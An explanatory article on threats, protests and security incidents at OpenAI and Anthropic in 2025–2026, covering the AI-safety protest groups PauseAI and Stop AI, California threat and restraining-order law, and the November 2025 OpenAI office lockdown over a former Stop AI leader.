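# Threats and security incidents at leading AI companies

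## The companies, the activists and the terms used for threats

Since late 2025, people who work for the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have faced threats of violence, and in April 2026 someone tried to firebomb a chief executive's home. People in the field call these companies AI labs. The two most relevant here are OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT and is led by Sam Altman, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude and is led by Dario Amodei. Google DeepMind, in London, is a lab of the same rank but is less involved in these events. OpenAI was founded in San Francisco in 2015, and former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic there in 2021. Both are still based in the city, near Silicon Valley's investors and engineers from Stanford and Berkeley, so a campaigner can protest outside both in one afternoon.

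The AI safety movement is a loose collection of researchers, charities and campaigners who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and want the labs to make it safer, slow down or stop. They most fear superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Such a system might pursue goals nobody chose, gain money and computing power, and become impossible to switch off. Some of these people work at the labs or did until recently. *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (Wright, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over what he called the industry's recklessness. A week later Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher, announced that he had left Google DeepMind and wrote that AI "has the potential to kill us all". Opponents call people with such views "doomers", usually as an insult.

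### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands, in May 2023. The name echoes an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a charity. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and has since spread to many countries. Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, a separate organisation.

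Stop AI grew out of a dispute within PauseAI US. Its founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, had both been involved in PauseAI. Kirchner also organised protests under the name No AGI (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do most of the intellectual work people do), and in February 2024 PauseAI US and No AGI held a lawful demonstration together outside OpenAI. The two men then wanted to break the law openly but nonviolently, for instance by chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors. Elmore refused to allow this. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman, and the pair launched Stop AI later in 2024. PauseAI US gave the same reason for the split in a public statement after the OpenAI lockdown. Both accounts come from PauseAI's side, at times when it had strong reason to distance itself from Stop AI, but they are broadly consistent with Stop AI's direct actions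 against OpenAI in 2025.

PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, with the option to resume if someone finds a way to build them safely. Stop AI wants a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligence. Their methods differ more than their aims. Volunteers for PauseAI US sign an agreement to obey the law and avoid violence. At protests, organisers check the signs and reject any that show blood, and one volunteer keeps the pavement clear. Stop AI also forbids violence, but it uses civil disobedience, including blockades, and accepts that arrests will follow. In April 2026 it announced that it had removed both of its founders during 2025.

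### What California law counts as a threat

Most of the incidents took place in California, whose statutes give fairly exact meanings to words that news reports use loosely.

The offence of criminal threat is in section 422 of the Penal Code, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 352* (2025) contains the wording in force during 2026. Prosecutors must prove five things:

- The accused wilfully threatened a crime that would kill or seriously injure someone.
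- The accused meant the words as a threat, whether or not they intended to act on them.
- The words, in their setting, were so unequivocal, unconditional, immediate and specific that they conveyed a serious purpose and an immediate prospect of action.
- The target felt sustained fear for their own safety or that of their immediate family.
- That fear was reasonable.

Suppose a man phones an engineer at work and tells her that he is in the car park with a gun and will shoot her when she comes out. She believes him and hides in her office until evening. He has committed the offence even if he is at home and owns no gun. An online post saying only that everyone who builds AI "will pay for it one day" falls well short of the offence, because it specifies no crime and no time.

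An attempted threat is also a crime, as the California Supreme Court held in *People v. Toledo*, so a threatening letter can lead to a conviction even if a guard intercepts it before the target reads it. The Legislature has amended section 422 twice since October 2025, most recently in *SB 239* (2026), which GovBuddy reproduces. Both amendments kept the definition of the crime and let judges impose harsher sentences for threats against certain public officials, but not against company executives.

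Section 422 works poorly when someone threatens the people in a building without naming any of them. A newer offence has covered that case since 1 January 2026. Under the California Legislature's *Penal Code section 422.3*, the threat may be against any person or persons at a workplace, school, place of worship or similar site, and the offence can apply if somebody reasonably fears for the others there. The California Governor's Office, in *Governor Newsom signs bill to prosecute threats against schools, workplaces* (2025), presented the law as closing a loophole. An email to a company's general inbox threatening to shoot whoever is in the lobby at noon would qualify if it left staff in lasting fear. An email expressing only the hope that the building burns down would not, because the sender has not threatened to do anything. The offence did not yet exist when OpenAI locked down in November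 2025.

"Credible threat" is the term most likely to mislead, because it has both an everyday and a legal meaning. Security staff use it for a threat that they think the person may have both the intent and the means to carry out. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 221* (2025) has the current definition for the state's stalking law, section 646.9 of the Penal Code. It defines a credible threat as one made in speech, in writing or through a pattern of conduct, in order to put the target in reasonable fear, and with the apparent ability to do the harm. The person does not have to intend to carry it out. A former contractor who emails an executive a photograph of his rifle with the words "see you tomorrow" has made a credible threat under this definition. A teenager overseas who threatens to kill a researcher with a laser from space would not meet it, because nobody could reasonably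 think him able to do it.

Stalking requires a credible threat and either repeated following or harassment. Harassment means at least two acts that share a purpose, seriously alarm or torment a particular person, and serve no legitimate end. A man who follows a researcher home on four evenings and leaves notes about how he will hurt her is stalking her. A protester who stands outside an office every Friday with a placard denouncing the chief executive by name is not stalking, because the protester has made no threat and the statute excludes constitutionally protected activity.

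A workplace restraining order is a civil measure that an employer can seek. Under California's Code of Civil Procedure, reproduced in WomensLaw's *527.8. Harassment, unlawful violence, or credible threat of violence at workplace*, a company can petition a court when an employee has suffered violence, a credible threat of violence or harassment with a connection to the workplace. Harassment became a ground only in January 2025, according to Juarez's *New California Law Allowing for Workplace Restraining Orders Against Harassment*. The code defines "credible threat of violence" in yet another way, as a knowing and wilful statement or course of conduct that would make a reasonable person afraid and has no legitimate purpose.

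A judge can grant a temporary order if there is reasonable proof of such a threat and that an employee would suffer great or irreparable harm without the order. The temporary order lasts up to 21 days, or 25 if the court postpones the hearing. The hearing requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, and the resulting order can last three years and be renewed. It can require the person to stay away from the employee, and the person may not own a gun while it is in effect. Deliberately disobeying it is a crime. An employer would have strong grounds for an order if a man wrote to a receptionist three times in a week that he would be waiting for her with a knife, but not if a customer swore at her once over a bill and walked out.

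Appeal judges enforce the standard. In *Technology Credit Union v. Rafat*, they overturned a workplace violence restraining order because the employer had too little evidence of a credible threat, according to HRD's *California Court of Appeal reverses workplace violence restraining order*. Courts also cannot use these orders to forbid protected speech, which matters to companies with regular protesters outside their offices.

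### Making a threat and posing one

Two other common terms come from security practice, and none of these statutes defines them. A lockdown is an order for staff to stay inside a building, with entry restricted, while someone checks a possible danger. A person of interest is someone a security team or police force watches or looks for because of worrying behaviour, whether or not they suspect that person of a crime.

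The reason for watching people who have broken no law comes from threat assessment, the practice of judging from a person's behaviour over time whether they are moving towards violence. *Threat Assessment* (Fein, Vossekuil and Holden, 1995) sets out the method for American police. Investigators identify a possible attacker, assess the risk, and then manage both the person and the risk, sometimes with help from family or mental health services. *Threat Assessment Glossary* (2019) includes court orders among the tools for this management. Fein and colleagues also distinguished making a threat from posing one, since many people who make threats never pose a danger and some who are dangerous never make a threat.

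Much of the evidence comes from a US Secret Service study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States between 1949 and 1996. The researchers collected court, police, medical and other records on each person and interviewed 24. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 1998) reported that none of the 43 who attacked had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of all 83 had made a direct threat to the target or to a law enforcement agency. Yet two-thirds had said something to relatives, friends or colleagues, or written something in a diary, that suggested they were considering an attack.

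These numbers support only half of the distinction, because the researchers started from attackers. They could measure how often attackers had made threats, but not how often people who make threats go on to attack. On that second question, Fein and Vossekuil offered a general observation that the overwhelming majority of cases known to the police end without an attack. The sample also leaves out anyone the police stopped in time because of a threat. The researchers acknowledged that there may be many such people and warned investigators against ignoring threats. The study is only a loose guide to the risk for AI executives, since business executives were the targets in 3 of the 74 attacks and near-attacks, compared with 25 for presidents.

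Even so, the distinction explains why a prosecutor and a security team may worry about different people. For example, a woman might send an executive a graphic death threat from another city, wanting to frighten him but with no thought of leaving home. She may well be guilty of a crime, but she poses little danger. A man who has never contacted the executive might tell his brother that he has bought a gun and knows when the executive leaves work. He may have committed no offence, but he is the one a security team should be looking for. No profile will identify him, since the people in the Secret Service study ranged in age from 16 to 73 and almost half had attended college. Investigators can instead look for preparation, such as choosing a target, learning the target's movements and getting hold of a weapon.

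### The main incidents, February 2025 to December 2026

The public record of these incidents is uneven. For the April 2026 attack, Fortune (2026) drew on a criminal complaint, the sworn statement of allegations that US prosecutors use to open a case. Those allegations are unproven. For the OpenAI lockdown, WIRED drew on leaked messages from the company's internal chat and an archived police scanner recording, which are good evidence of what staff and police heard that day but much weaker evidence that it was true. The Wall Street Journal viewed records of an encounter in Anthropic's lobby.

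Two cases involving chatbot users began with Anthropic's reports to the authorities. Common Dreams took its account of one from The San Francisco Standard, and Radar Digital, a minor outlet, covered the other in *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*. The sources for the 2026 protest arrests are ordinary news reports: Wilkins's *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (2026), Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026), and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

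Of the ten main incidents, five were protests or their legal aftermath, with no reported threat of violence.

- February 2025: police arrest protesters for locking the front doors of an OpenAI office in San Francisco, as WIRED reported.
- At some point in 2025: Anthropic tells police that a Claude user claimed to have bought a rifle and to have Amodei "in his sights".
- November 2025: a member of Stop AI's legal defence team serves Altman with a subpoena on a theatre stage, according to Goldman.
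- 21 November 2025: OpenAI tells its San Francisco staff to stay inside after a reported threat from a man formerly in Stop AI.
- Early December 2025: Reichstadter enters San Francisco County Jail, accused of breaching a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises, also according to Goldman.
- 10 April 2026: someone tries to firebomb Altman's home; the accused, Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, was in jail on state charges as of 13 April.
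- 15 April 2026: a man in Anthropic's lobby tells a guard that an executive is "going to be killed" and that he needs to warn someone.
- 10 August 2026: some 13 students occupy OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, and police make arrests.
- 19 November 2026: police arrest four people at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company goes public.
- 3 December 2026: news emerges that South Korean police visited a man who had typed a threat against Anthropic's headquarters to Claude; they found no dangerous materials.

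## Protest, trespass and threat at company offices

In early March 2026, about three dozen people protested outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters against the company's new contract with the Pentagon. They chanted, and someone chalked "Quit your job!" on the street. People who appeared to be employees walked in and out avoiding eye contact, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*. David Krueger, a computer science professor, warned his fellow protesters that AI "will kill everybody". All of this was lawful protest. Staff could come and go, and Krueger's warning about AI was not a threat of violence.

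Civil disobedience means openly breaking a law and accepting arrest for it. Intimidation means trying to get one's way by making people afraid, and it is not always criminal. A man who silently photographs each employee leaving a building may frighten them without committing an offence. A threat goes further by conveying that someone will be hurt. The difficult cases fall between civil disobedience and intimidation, because a blockade can frighten people whatever the protesters intend.

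### The blockades of OpenAI

Stop AI began blocking OpenAI's doors in October 2024 and continued after members faced charges. In 2024, three members chained themselves to the doors to stop employees from getting to work, according to *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (Levy, 2025). The best documented blockade took place on Saturday 22 February 2025. Sam Kirchner announced through a megaphone that the group would lock the doors, and Guido Reichstadter put a steel chain through the handles. They then sat down in front of the doors with others, including Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

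OpenAI called 911. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* (2026). The protesters refused, so police cited them and cut the chain.

According to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, the offices were closed that day, so few employees can have been there to be frightened. Anyone inside had one good reason for concern, because the chained front door could slow their escape in a fire.

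The group's language was more troubling than its use of a chain. Kirchner said through the megaphone that OpenAI "should not exist", and Stop AI later accused the company in a post of the "attempted murder of everyone". An engineer who reads that may well wonder what the group would think justified in stopping her. But the same post described the group's actions as non-violent, and neither statement comes close to meeting California's definition of a criminal threat.

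Kaufmyn faced four misdemeanour charges: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with it, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. The District Attorney's summary described the last charge as refusing to disperse at a riot, but the law also covers people who stay at an unlawful assembly after police have warned them to leave. None of the trial evidence that prosecutors described involved violence against a person.

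Sit-ins inside an office are more intrusive. Wilkins reported that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026. Staff could reasonably have been alarmed until it was clear what the students wanted. Protesters who refuse to leave private premises can usually be arrested for that alone, even if they are polite.

### Kaufmyn's trial

Stop AI wanted a trial, and the three defendants, Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn, hoped to use it to publicise the danger they saw. All three readily admitted that they had obstructed OpenAI's business. In Stop AI's notice for a press conference before the first trial date, Kirchner said they had acted on a "legal and moral obligation". The court postponed the trial from 21 November 2025 to 5 December and then to 29 January 2026. Kirchner missed the November hearing, and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest.

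Their defence was necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Reichstadter had claimed a "right of necessity" on the day of the blockade, just before he chained the doors. Kaufmyn said before trial that the defendants believed there was a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone else would do if they believed the same. If she is right about the risk, even a small delay would easily outweigh the harm of a few hours of trespass.

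However, a necessity defence in California requires more than a sincere belief. The defendant must show, among other things, that there was an emergency, that there was no adequate lawful alternative, and that a reasonable person would also have thought the act necessary. Chaining the doors of a closed office does not obviously delay superintelligence. The defendants also had lawful alternatives, such as the lobbying and permitted marches PauseAI was already organising, though Stop AI could reply that these had not slowed the labs either.

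Kaufmyn was the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. She faced up to a year in jail and guessed she would get about 30 days. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at UC Berkeley, testified as an expert witness, and Kaufmyn said afterwards that his testimony had made her expect a better result. The jury convicted her on all four counts, and prosecutors announced the verdict on 9 June 2026. According to *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli site ynet, the jury did not accept that fear of AI justified breaking the law. Juries don't give reasons for their verdicts, so the jurors may have doubted the danger, or only that chaining a door was a sensible response to it.

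The judge, Michael Begert, sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven because each day in custody counted as two. He also ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters and to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported these details and quoted her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, as saying that Begert had dismissed the business-interference charge "because of first amendment issues", which would leave three of the four convictions in place. Mishaan planned to challenge the stay-away order at the next court date.

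Kaufmyn began her term on 14 August 2026, aged 69. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) said she was believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest, but Reichstadter had been in San Francisco County Jail the previous December. He had not been convicted of anything, so Kaufmyn may still be the first to serve a sentence.

### Hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

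On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike near an entrance to Anthropic's headquarters, where he set up a folding chair and a chalkboard. He wanted Dario Amodei to meet him, acknowledge that AI might destroy humanity and call for an end to its development. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a similar protest outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Neither company responded, according to *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026). Reichstadter lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days and ended the strike when, in his words, his "body was beginning to shut down".

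Neither *Inside the AI resistance* nor Gazetteer SF mentions an arrest or a charge over Reichstadter's hunger strike. Sitting with a sign near a building is ordinary protest, and refusing food is not a crime.

A hunger strike is still coercive, unlike holding a placard. An employee who passed Reichstadter every morning could reasonably have feared that he would collapse or die there, and could have felt that he was making them responsible for it. Some people would call that emotional blackmail. But he endangered only himself, so the strike gave staff no grounds to fear for their own safety. He used harsh language, calling the industry a "malignant conspiracy" when he ended the strike. He also named Amodei in his demands, but publicly demanding a meeting is very different from stalking.

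### Who served the subpoena on Sam Altman

On 3 November 2025, Altman had just sat down for a public conversation with the basketball coach Steve Kerr at a San Francisco theatre when a man climbed onto the stage from the audience, holding out a piece of paper. The host, Manny Yekutiel, got up to block him. The man said he had a subpoena for Altman, the audience booed, and security staff led him away. The incident involved no crime, but it is the one most likely to have caused immediate fear, because everyone on stage had good reason to fear an attack in the few seconds before the man explained himself.

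Reports differed on who served the document. Stop AI wrote on X that "our public defender" had done it, while KQED and Goldman both described the man as a member of the group's defence team. The best evidence comes from his employer, the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, a city agency that represents people who cannot afford a lawyer. It confirmed that he was one of its investigators, as Simon and Council (2025) reported in *Sam Altman apparently subpoenaed moments into SF talk with Steve Kerr*. He was working on the defendants' case, so "defence team" is loosely accurate, but "public defender" is misleading if it suggests that he was their lawyer. The agency's account does not support the idea that a Stop AI activist rushed the stage.

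The office said that its investigator had lawfully served Altman as a potential witness in a pending criminal case, after several failed attempts to serve him at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal. Yekutiel passed the document to someone else and Altman never touched it, but California courts treat a person as served even if they refuse to take the document.

Altman's lawyers asked the court to quash the subpoena, and on 21 November Judge Maria Evangelista left the decision to the trial judge. A judge quashed it in December, according to Gazetteer SF. When Kaufmyn's own trial opened in 2026, she still hoped to have it reissued.

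### Reichstadter's arrest and the argument over stay-away orders

A judge had ordered Reichstadter to stay off OpenAI's premises after one of his earlier arrests. On 3 December 2025 he announced on X that he would keep protesting against the company, and police arrested him outside its headquarters the next day. KQED reported that he was still in jail without bond on 5 December. His alleged offence was being present there, and KQED described no threat or violence by him.

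Staff could reasonably have feared another blockade, since Reichstadter had chained their doors before and had just said he would be back. They may also have feared something worse, because he arrived less than two weeks after a lockdown that police had linked to Kirchner, his co-founder at Stop AI. Employees could hardly have been expected to know that the two men had gone separate ways. Even news reports differed on whether Reichstadter was still part of the group. Morgan wrote that he had left Stop AI in August 2025, KQED still called him a member in December, and Gazetteer SF described him as affiliated with it in 2026.

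He was still awaiting trial over the blockade as of 23 February 2026, according to Morgan, whose report is the latest dated one on his case. He was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened, and spoke at her press conference.

OpenAI did not respond to KQED's request for comment, but there is a straightforward argument for a stay-away order. Without one, guards have to wait until someone who has repeatedly blocked the doors takes out the chain again. With one, police can act earlier, and employees do not have to judge each morning what he has come to do. He can still publish, march and lobby elsewhere. Kaufmyn's order keeps her about 18 metres away, close enough for people at the door to hear her megaphone. District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said the verdict against Kaufmyn rejected the idea that "protesters can endanger public safety as a means to an end".

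These orders differ from the workplace restraining orders that companies can seek in civil court, which require proof of a credible threat of violence. Kaufmyn's order was part of a criminal sentence and Reichstadter's followed an arrest, so neither required that proof. The orders are therefore not evidence that either person threatened OpenAI's staff.

Protesters have a serious case that stay-away orders suppress dissent. In February 2025 the police told Kaufmyn that she could lawfully continue protesting on the pavement a few feet away. An order to stay 20 yards from the headquarters presumably covers that pavement, so she could now be arrested for doing what the officers had suggested. The location matters to these campaigners because OpenAI's employees are among the people they want to reach. Reichstadter went to jail before any jury had heard the evidence against him.

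Some critics also accuse OpenAI of using the courts to intimidate opponents. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, quotes a member of Encode, a group that had worked on a California AI transparency bill. OpenAI had subpoenaed his private communications about the bill, and he believed the company was using its lawsuit against Elon Musk as a pretext. This is one recipient's view of OpenAI's motives, but it shows that a subpoena can feel like intimidation to people on either side.

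The objection is much stronger against jailing someone without bond before trial than against a 20-yard limit after a conviction. There is little sign that Kaufmyn's order silenced Stop AI. She said the group had begun moving its demonstrations to City Hall before the court imposed the order, because legislators are the ones who can stop the companies.

### Whether past protest predicts later danger

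According to WIRED, a message to staff during OpenAI's office lockdown on 21 November 2025 said that the man who had caused the alarm had "previously been on site" at the company's San Francisco facilities. Kirchner, who had just broken with Stop AI, had been there before. He had helped to organise a lawful protest there in February 2024 and held the megaphone at the blockade a year later.

OpenAI had reason to mention it. Someone who has been to an office several times knows where the doors are and cares enough about the company to turn up. A protest is also a chance to do the kind of preparation that threat assessors look for. Kirchner's history might look like a progression, from a lawful demonstration to a blockade and then to whatever had frightened his colleagues in November.

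Reichstadter and Kaufmyn also went as far as the blockade, but no report accuses either of them of violence. Reichstadter has been protesting since at least 2022, when he went on hunger strike over climate change for two weeks and spent 28 hours on top of a Washington bridge to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling. He was using much the same methods three years later. Their cases show that civil disobedience does not always lead to violence, though two people are too few to prove that it is harmless.

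Past attendance at protests is a poor guide to who will become violent. Suppose 500 people have protested outside a lab's offices and one of them will eventually attack somebody. That may be a much higher rate than among the general public, but a security team that treats every protester as a danger will be wrong about 499 of them. It will also miss any attacker who has never been to a protest. Goldman reported that PauseAI and Stop AI both say the man accused of the April 2026 attack on Altman's home was never a member of either group.

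Protest might reduce the danger of violence. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman that nonviolent organising was even more important after the attack because it would "give people something other than violence to do". She has an interest in believing this, and nobody has tested the idea on this movement.

A change in a protester's behaviour is more informative about the threat they pose than their attendance at protests. Kirchner's colleagues were alarmed because he allegedly assaulted one of them and reportedly made remarks abandoning nonviolence, and neither happened at a protest outside OpenAI. Stop AI's civil disobedience is public, and participants announce what they will do, give their names and wait for the police. A security team has more reason to worry when a participant stops doing this and drops out of sight.

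## The OpenAI office lockdown of November 2025

On Friday 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay inside because Sam Kirchner, a former leader of Stop AI, might want to hurt them. Kirchner had co-founded the group the year before and helped to blockade the company's doors. No attack followed, but Kirchner vanished that day and was apparently still missing the following summer. OpenAI had to judge within hours how dangerous he was, and much of what it knew seems to have come from a few people who had just fallen out with him.

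Kirchner was 27 and had worked as an electrical technician and a delivery driver. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, an essay hostile to the movement, reports that he once spent four months in a homeless shelter. The Atlantic interviewed several of his colleagues in the two weeks after he disappeared. They described him as hot-headed and dogmatic, and under great strain from his belief that AI would soon kill everyone. He often said it might kill his sister. But he had also publicly committed himself to nonviolence many times, and his friends said they had believed him.

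### The quarrel inside Stop AI

On 28 October Stop AI elected a new leader to replace Kirchner: Matthew Hall, who goes by Yakko and had joined only that year. Hall wanted the group to offer people some hope as well as frighten them, while Kirchner preferred a bleaker message. Hall told The Atlantic he thought this had left Kirchner feeling "betrayed and scared".

On Sunday 16 November the group met to plan a demonstration, and Kirchner argued with the others about the wording of its message. The meeting fell apart, and Kirchner walked out, saying he would go ahead with his own idea alone. According to Hall, Kirchner confronted him later that evening, demanded access to Stop AI's money, and punched him several times in the head when he refused.

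Wynd Kaufmyn, the retired teacher who later went to jail over the February blockade, did not see the alleged assault, but she went to the hospital with Hall, where staff checked him for concussion. Hall showed The Atlantic his discharge form, which is good evidence that he sought treatment but not of who hit him. Stop AI said that Kirchner "accepted responsibility" when members met him afterwards. Kirchner has not publicly given his account, and The Atlantic could not reach him.

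On Monday morning, Hall said, Kirchner was apologetic but seemed torn, and complained that the movement was going too slowly and that nonviolence wasn't working. Hall believed Kirchner's exact words were "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." He was recalling a conversation with someone who had allegedly beaten him up the day before, so the wording may be inexact. The remark could mean an intention to smash a window or shoot someone, or only anger and exhaustion, but it was alarming so soon after the alleged assault. Around this time, members of Stop AI called the San Francisco police to say they were worried about what Kirchner might do. Hall and Kaufmyn said that nothing came of the call.

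The group dealt with the matter privately for the next few days, keeping Kirchner away from the money and expelling him. In its statement of 22 November, most of which Techdirt reproduces, Stop AI said that he had agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done, and that members were still in contact with him on Thursday evening. They did not think then that he was an immediate threat, or that he had a weapon or could get one.

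Stop AI probably should have warned the AI labs on Monday. By the group's own account, Hall already feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against people at these companies. The members had reasons to hold back, since Kirchner had apologised and was still talking to them, and reporting a friend to the company he had spent a year denouncing is a serious step. But a private call to OpenAI's security staff would have given them four more days to ask the police what they knew and brief the door guards, without alarming the whole workforce.

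### Friday 21 November

Just before 4 a.m., Kirchner posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI, without mentioning an expulsion or a threat. Four hours later he was supposed to be on the steps of the San Francisco courthouse, where Stop AI had invited journalists to hear from the three defendants in the blockade case before a hearing. According to KQED, Kaufmyn and Guido Reichstadter spoke to the press that day. Kirchner missed the hearing, and the judge issued a bench warrant for his arrest.

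His absence worried the others, so they went to his apartment in Oakland. They found the door unlocked and nobody there. He had left his laptop and phone behind but taken his bicycle. The members called the police again and began contacting security staff at the major AI companies.

At about 11 a.m., San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man making threats near one of OpenAI's offices. OpenAI then warned its staff on Slack. In the main message, which Wilkins quotes from WIRED's report in *OpenAI Locks Down Office After Violent Threat*, the company wrote that, according to its information, an activist from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". The company also circulated photographs of the activist, according to Hoodline's *Alleged Threat Sends OpenAI's Mission Bay HQ Into Lockdown* (2025), a second-hand account written with help from AI.

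A senior member of the security team later told staff that there was "no indication of active threat activity" and that the company was taking measured precautions while it continued to assess the situation. Employees had to stay inside for the time being. When they left, they were to take off their badges and avoid wearing anything with the OpenAI logo.

Stop AI named Kirchner publicly the next day. It said that it did not know where he was or what he intended, and that he might be a danger to himself or others.

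### Whether anyone heard a threat

By Friday afternoon OpenAI had several warnings, but they may all have come from the same few people. Stop AI was contacting the labs, someone had called 911, and the police had identified a suspect. The Atlantic attributed a series of 911 calls to Kirchner's fellow activists, and Techdirt cites a report that Stop AI had only four full-time members and about 15 part-time volunteers. If a member of Stop AI told the police that Kirchner was dangerous, and the police then told OpenAI, a security officer who treated the police alert as confirmation of Stop AI's warning would be counting the same evidence twice.

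There is no good evidence that Kirchner threatened OpenAI directly. Wilkins wrote that the company had "allegedly received a violent threat", which many readers will have taken to mean an email or a phone call. OpenAI said in its message that he had expressed an interest in hurting people, but it did not say whom or mention any communication from him. Stop AI said on 22 November that it was "unaware of any specific threat that has been issued".

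The police heard a much worse version. In early December, The San Francisco Standard reported that callers told police on the day of the lockdown that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices to "murder people". Futurism's *Anti-AI Activist on the Run as Police Warn That He's Armed* quotes a similar passage from The Atlantic, in which callers warned that he had threatened to buy high-powered weapons and kill people at OpenAI.

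This is hard to reconcile with Stop AI's statement. One of the callers may have heard something that the group's leaders had not, or Stop AI may have meant only that Kirchner had not sent a threat to a company. The story may also have changed as people passed it on. A frightened friend could have told the emergency operator that Kirchner might buy a gun and go to OpenAI, the operator could have typed that he was threatening to do so, and an officer could have read this out over the radio as fact. A recording of the calls would probably settle the question. Until someone publishes one, the claims about murder rest on callers whom the news reports do not name. The evidence that Kirchner renounced nonviolence is stronger, because Hall described the conversation under his own name.

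Some early reports, including one in City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute think tank, also said it was unclear whether the 911 call was about Kirchner. By 5 December KQED was reporting that the authorities believed the threats had come from him. The description of a man making threats "near" an office may wrongly suggest that someone saw him outside the building. The callers reportedly said that he had threatened to go there, and OpenAI's security team had no sign of anything happening at the time.

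The lack of a direct threat would matter a great deal to a prosecutor, because saying that "the nonviolence ship has sailed" specifies no crime, victim or time, and so falls far short of a criminal threat under California law. It matters much less to a security team, because the Secret Service's research suggests that attackers are more likely to reveal their thoughts to people around them than to threaten the target. A worried call from a man's friends is therefore a more useful warning than an angry email from a stranger, although plenty of people say alarming things to their friends in a bad week and then do nothing.

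### The money and the weapon

City Journal misreported Stop AI's statement about the assault, presenting the fear of a member, Hall, as Kirchner's stated purpose. It wrote that, according to Stop AI, Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused to let him buy a weapon with the group's funds. Stop AI had said that the member refused him access to funds, and that Kirchner's behaviour and his remarks renouncing nonviolence then made the member afraid that he might get a weapon. Hall was less specific when he told The Atlantic that, given Kirchner's demeanour, he was concerned about "what he might use that money on".

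The difference is important because asking for gun money would be a concrete step towards an attack. But the demand has a more ordinary explanation. Kirchner had stormed out of a planning meeting a few hours earlier, promising to carry out his own idea for the demonstration, and he would have needed money for that. He had also helped found the group and may have felt that the money was partly his. It is therefore a guess that he wanted the money for a weapon. The callers reportedly claimed that he had talked about buying weapons, which is some evidence for the guess, with the weaknesses already described.

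Nobody has reported that Kirchner had a gun. Techdirt summarised WIRED as saying that he may have tried to acquire weapons. Stop AI thought he had neither a weapon nor the means to get one, although his colleagues could easily have been wrong. California makes gun buyers wait ten days to collect a gun from a dealer. If he first set out to buy one on the night he asked Hall for money, he could not have lawfully collected it before 26 November. This made a shooting on the day of the lockdown less likely but did not rule it out, because he could have bought a gun earlier or illegally. He could also have used a different weapon.

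Police nevertheless warned their officers that he could be armed and dangerous. Futurism's headline said police were warning that he was armed. The article cited the police alert and the callers' claim that he had threatened to buy weapons, but it did not report that anyone had seen him with one. Police have good reason to assume the worst in an internal alert, because an officer who wrongly thinks a suspect is unarmed may die. But the warning also increases the risk to the suspect, because an officer who believes he has a rifle in his bag is more likely to draw a gun.

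### Danger to others or to himself

The people closest to Kirchner seem to have shifted their emphasis toward his own safety. On 21 November they were worried enough about other people's safety to call the police and contact the labs. In its statement the next day, Stop AI mentioned danger to Kirchner before danger to others. In a separate message, the group asked him to let it know he was okay and told him that, as far as it knew, he had not yet "crossed a line you can't come back from". Remmelt Ellen, another Stop AI activist, wrote, "I hope he's alive."

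By early December his colleagues had told The Atlantic that they didn't think he was a danger to the public. They were more afraid for his mental and physical health, and thought he was probably hiding somewhere, hurt and embarrassed. Kaufmyn and another activist who knew him suspected he had gone camping, which would fit the missing bicycle.

Hall's behaviour is the best evidence that they meant it. He had more reason than anyone to be afraid of Kirchner, yet he spent weeks looking for him, according to Briefly's *Bay Area tech activist's dramatic disappearance leads to grueling search*, which reproduces part of an SFGATE report. He probably would not have done so if he had expected Kirchner to shoot him. Hall may have been trying to reach Kirchner before Kirchner hurt someone, and Stop AI had an interest in playing down the danger because a trial was coming up. On 21 November, however,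 the group had an interest in emphasising the danger, because many people would have held it responsible if it had kept quiet and Kirchner had attacked OpenAI that day.

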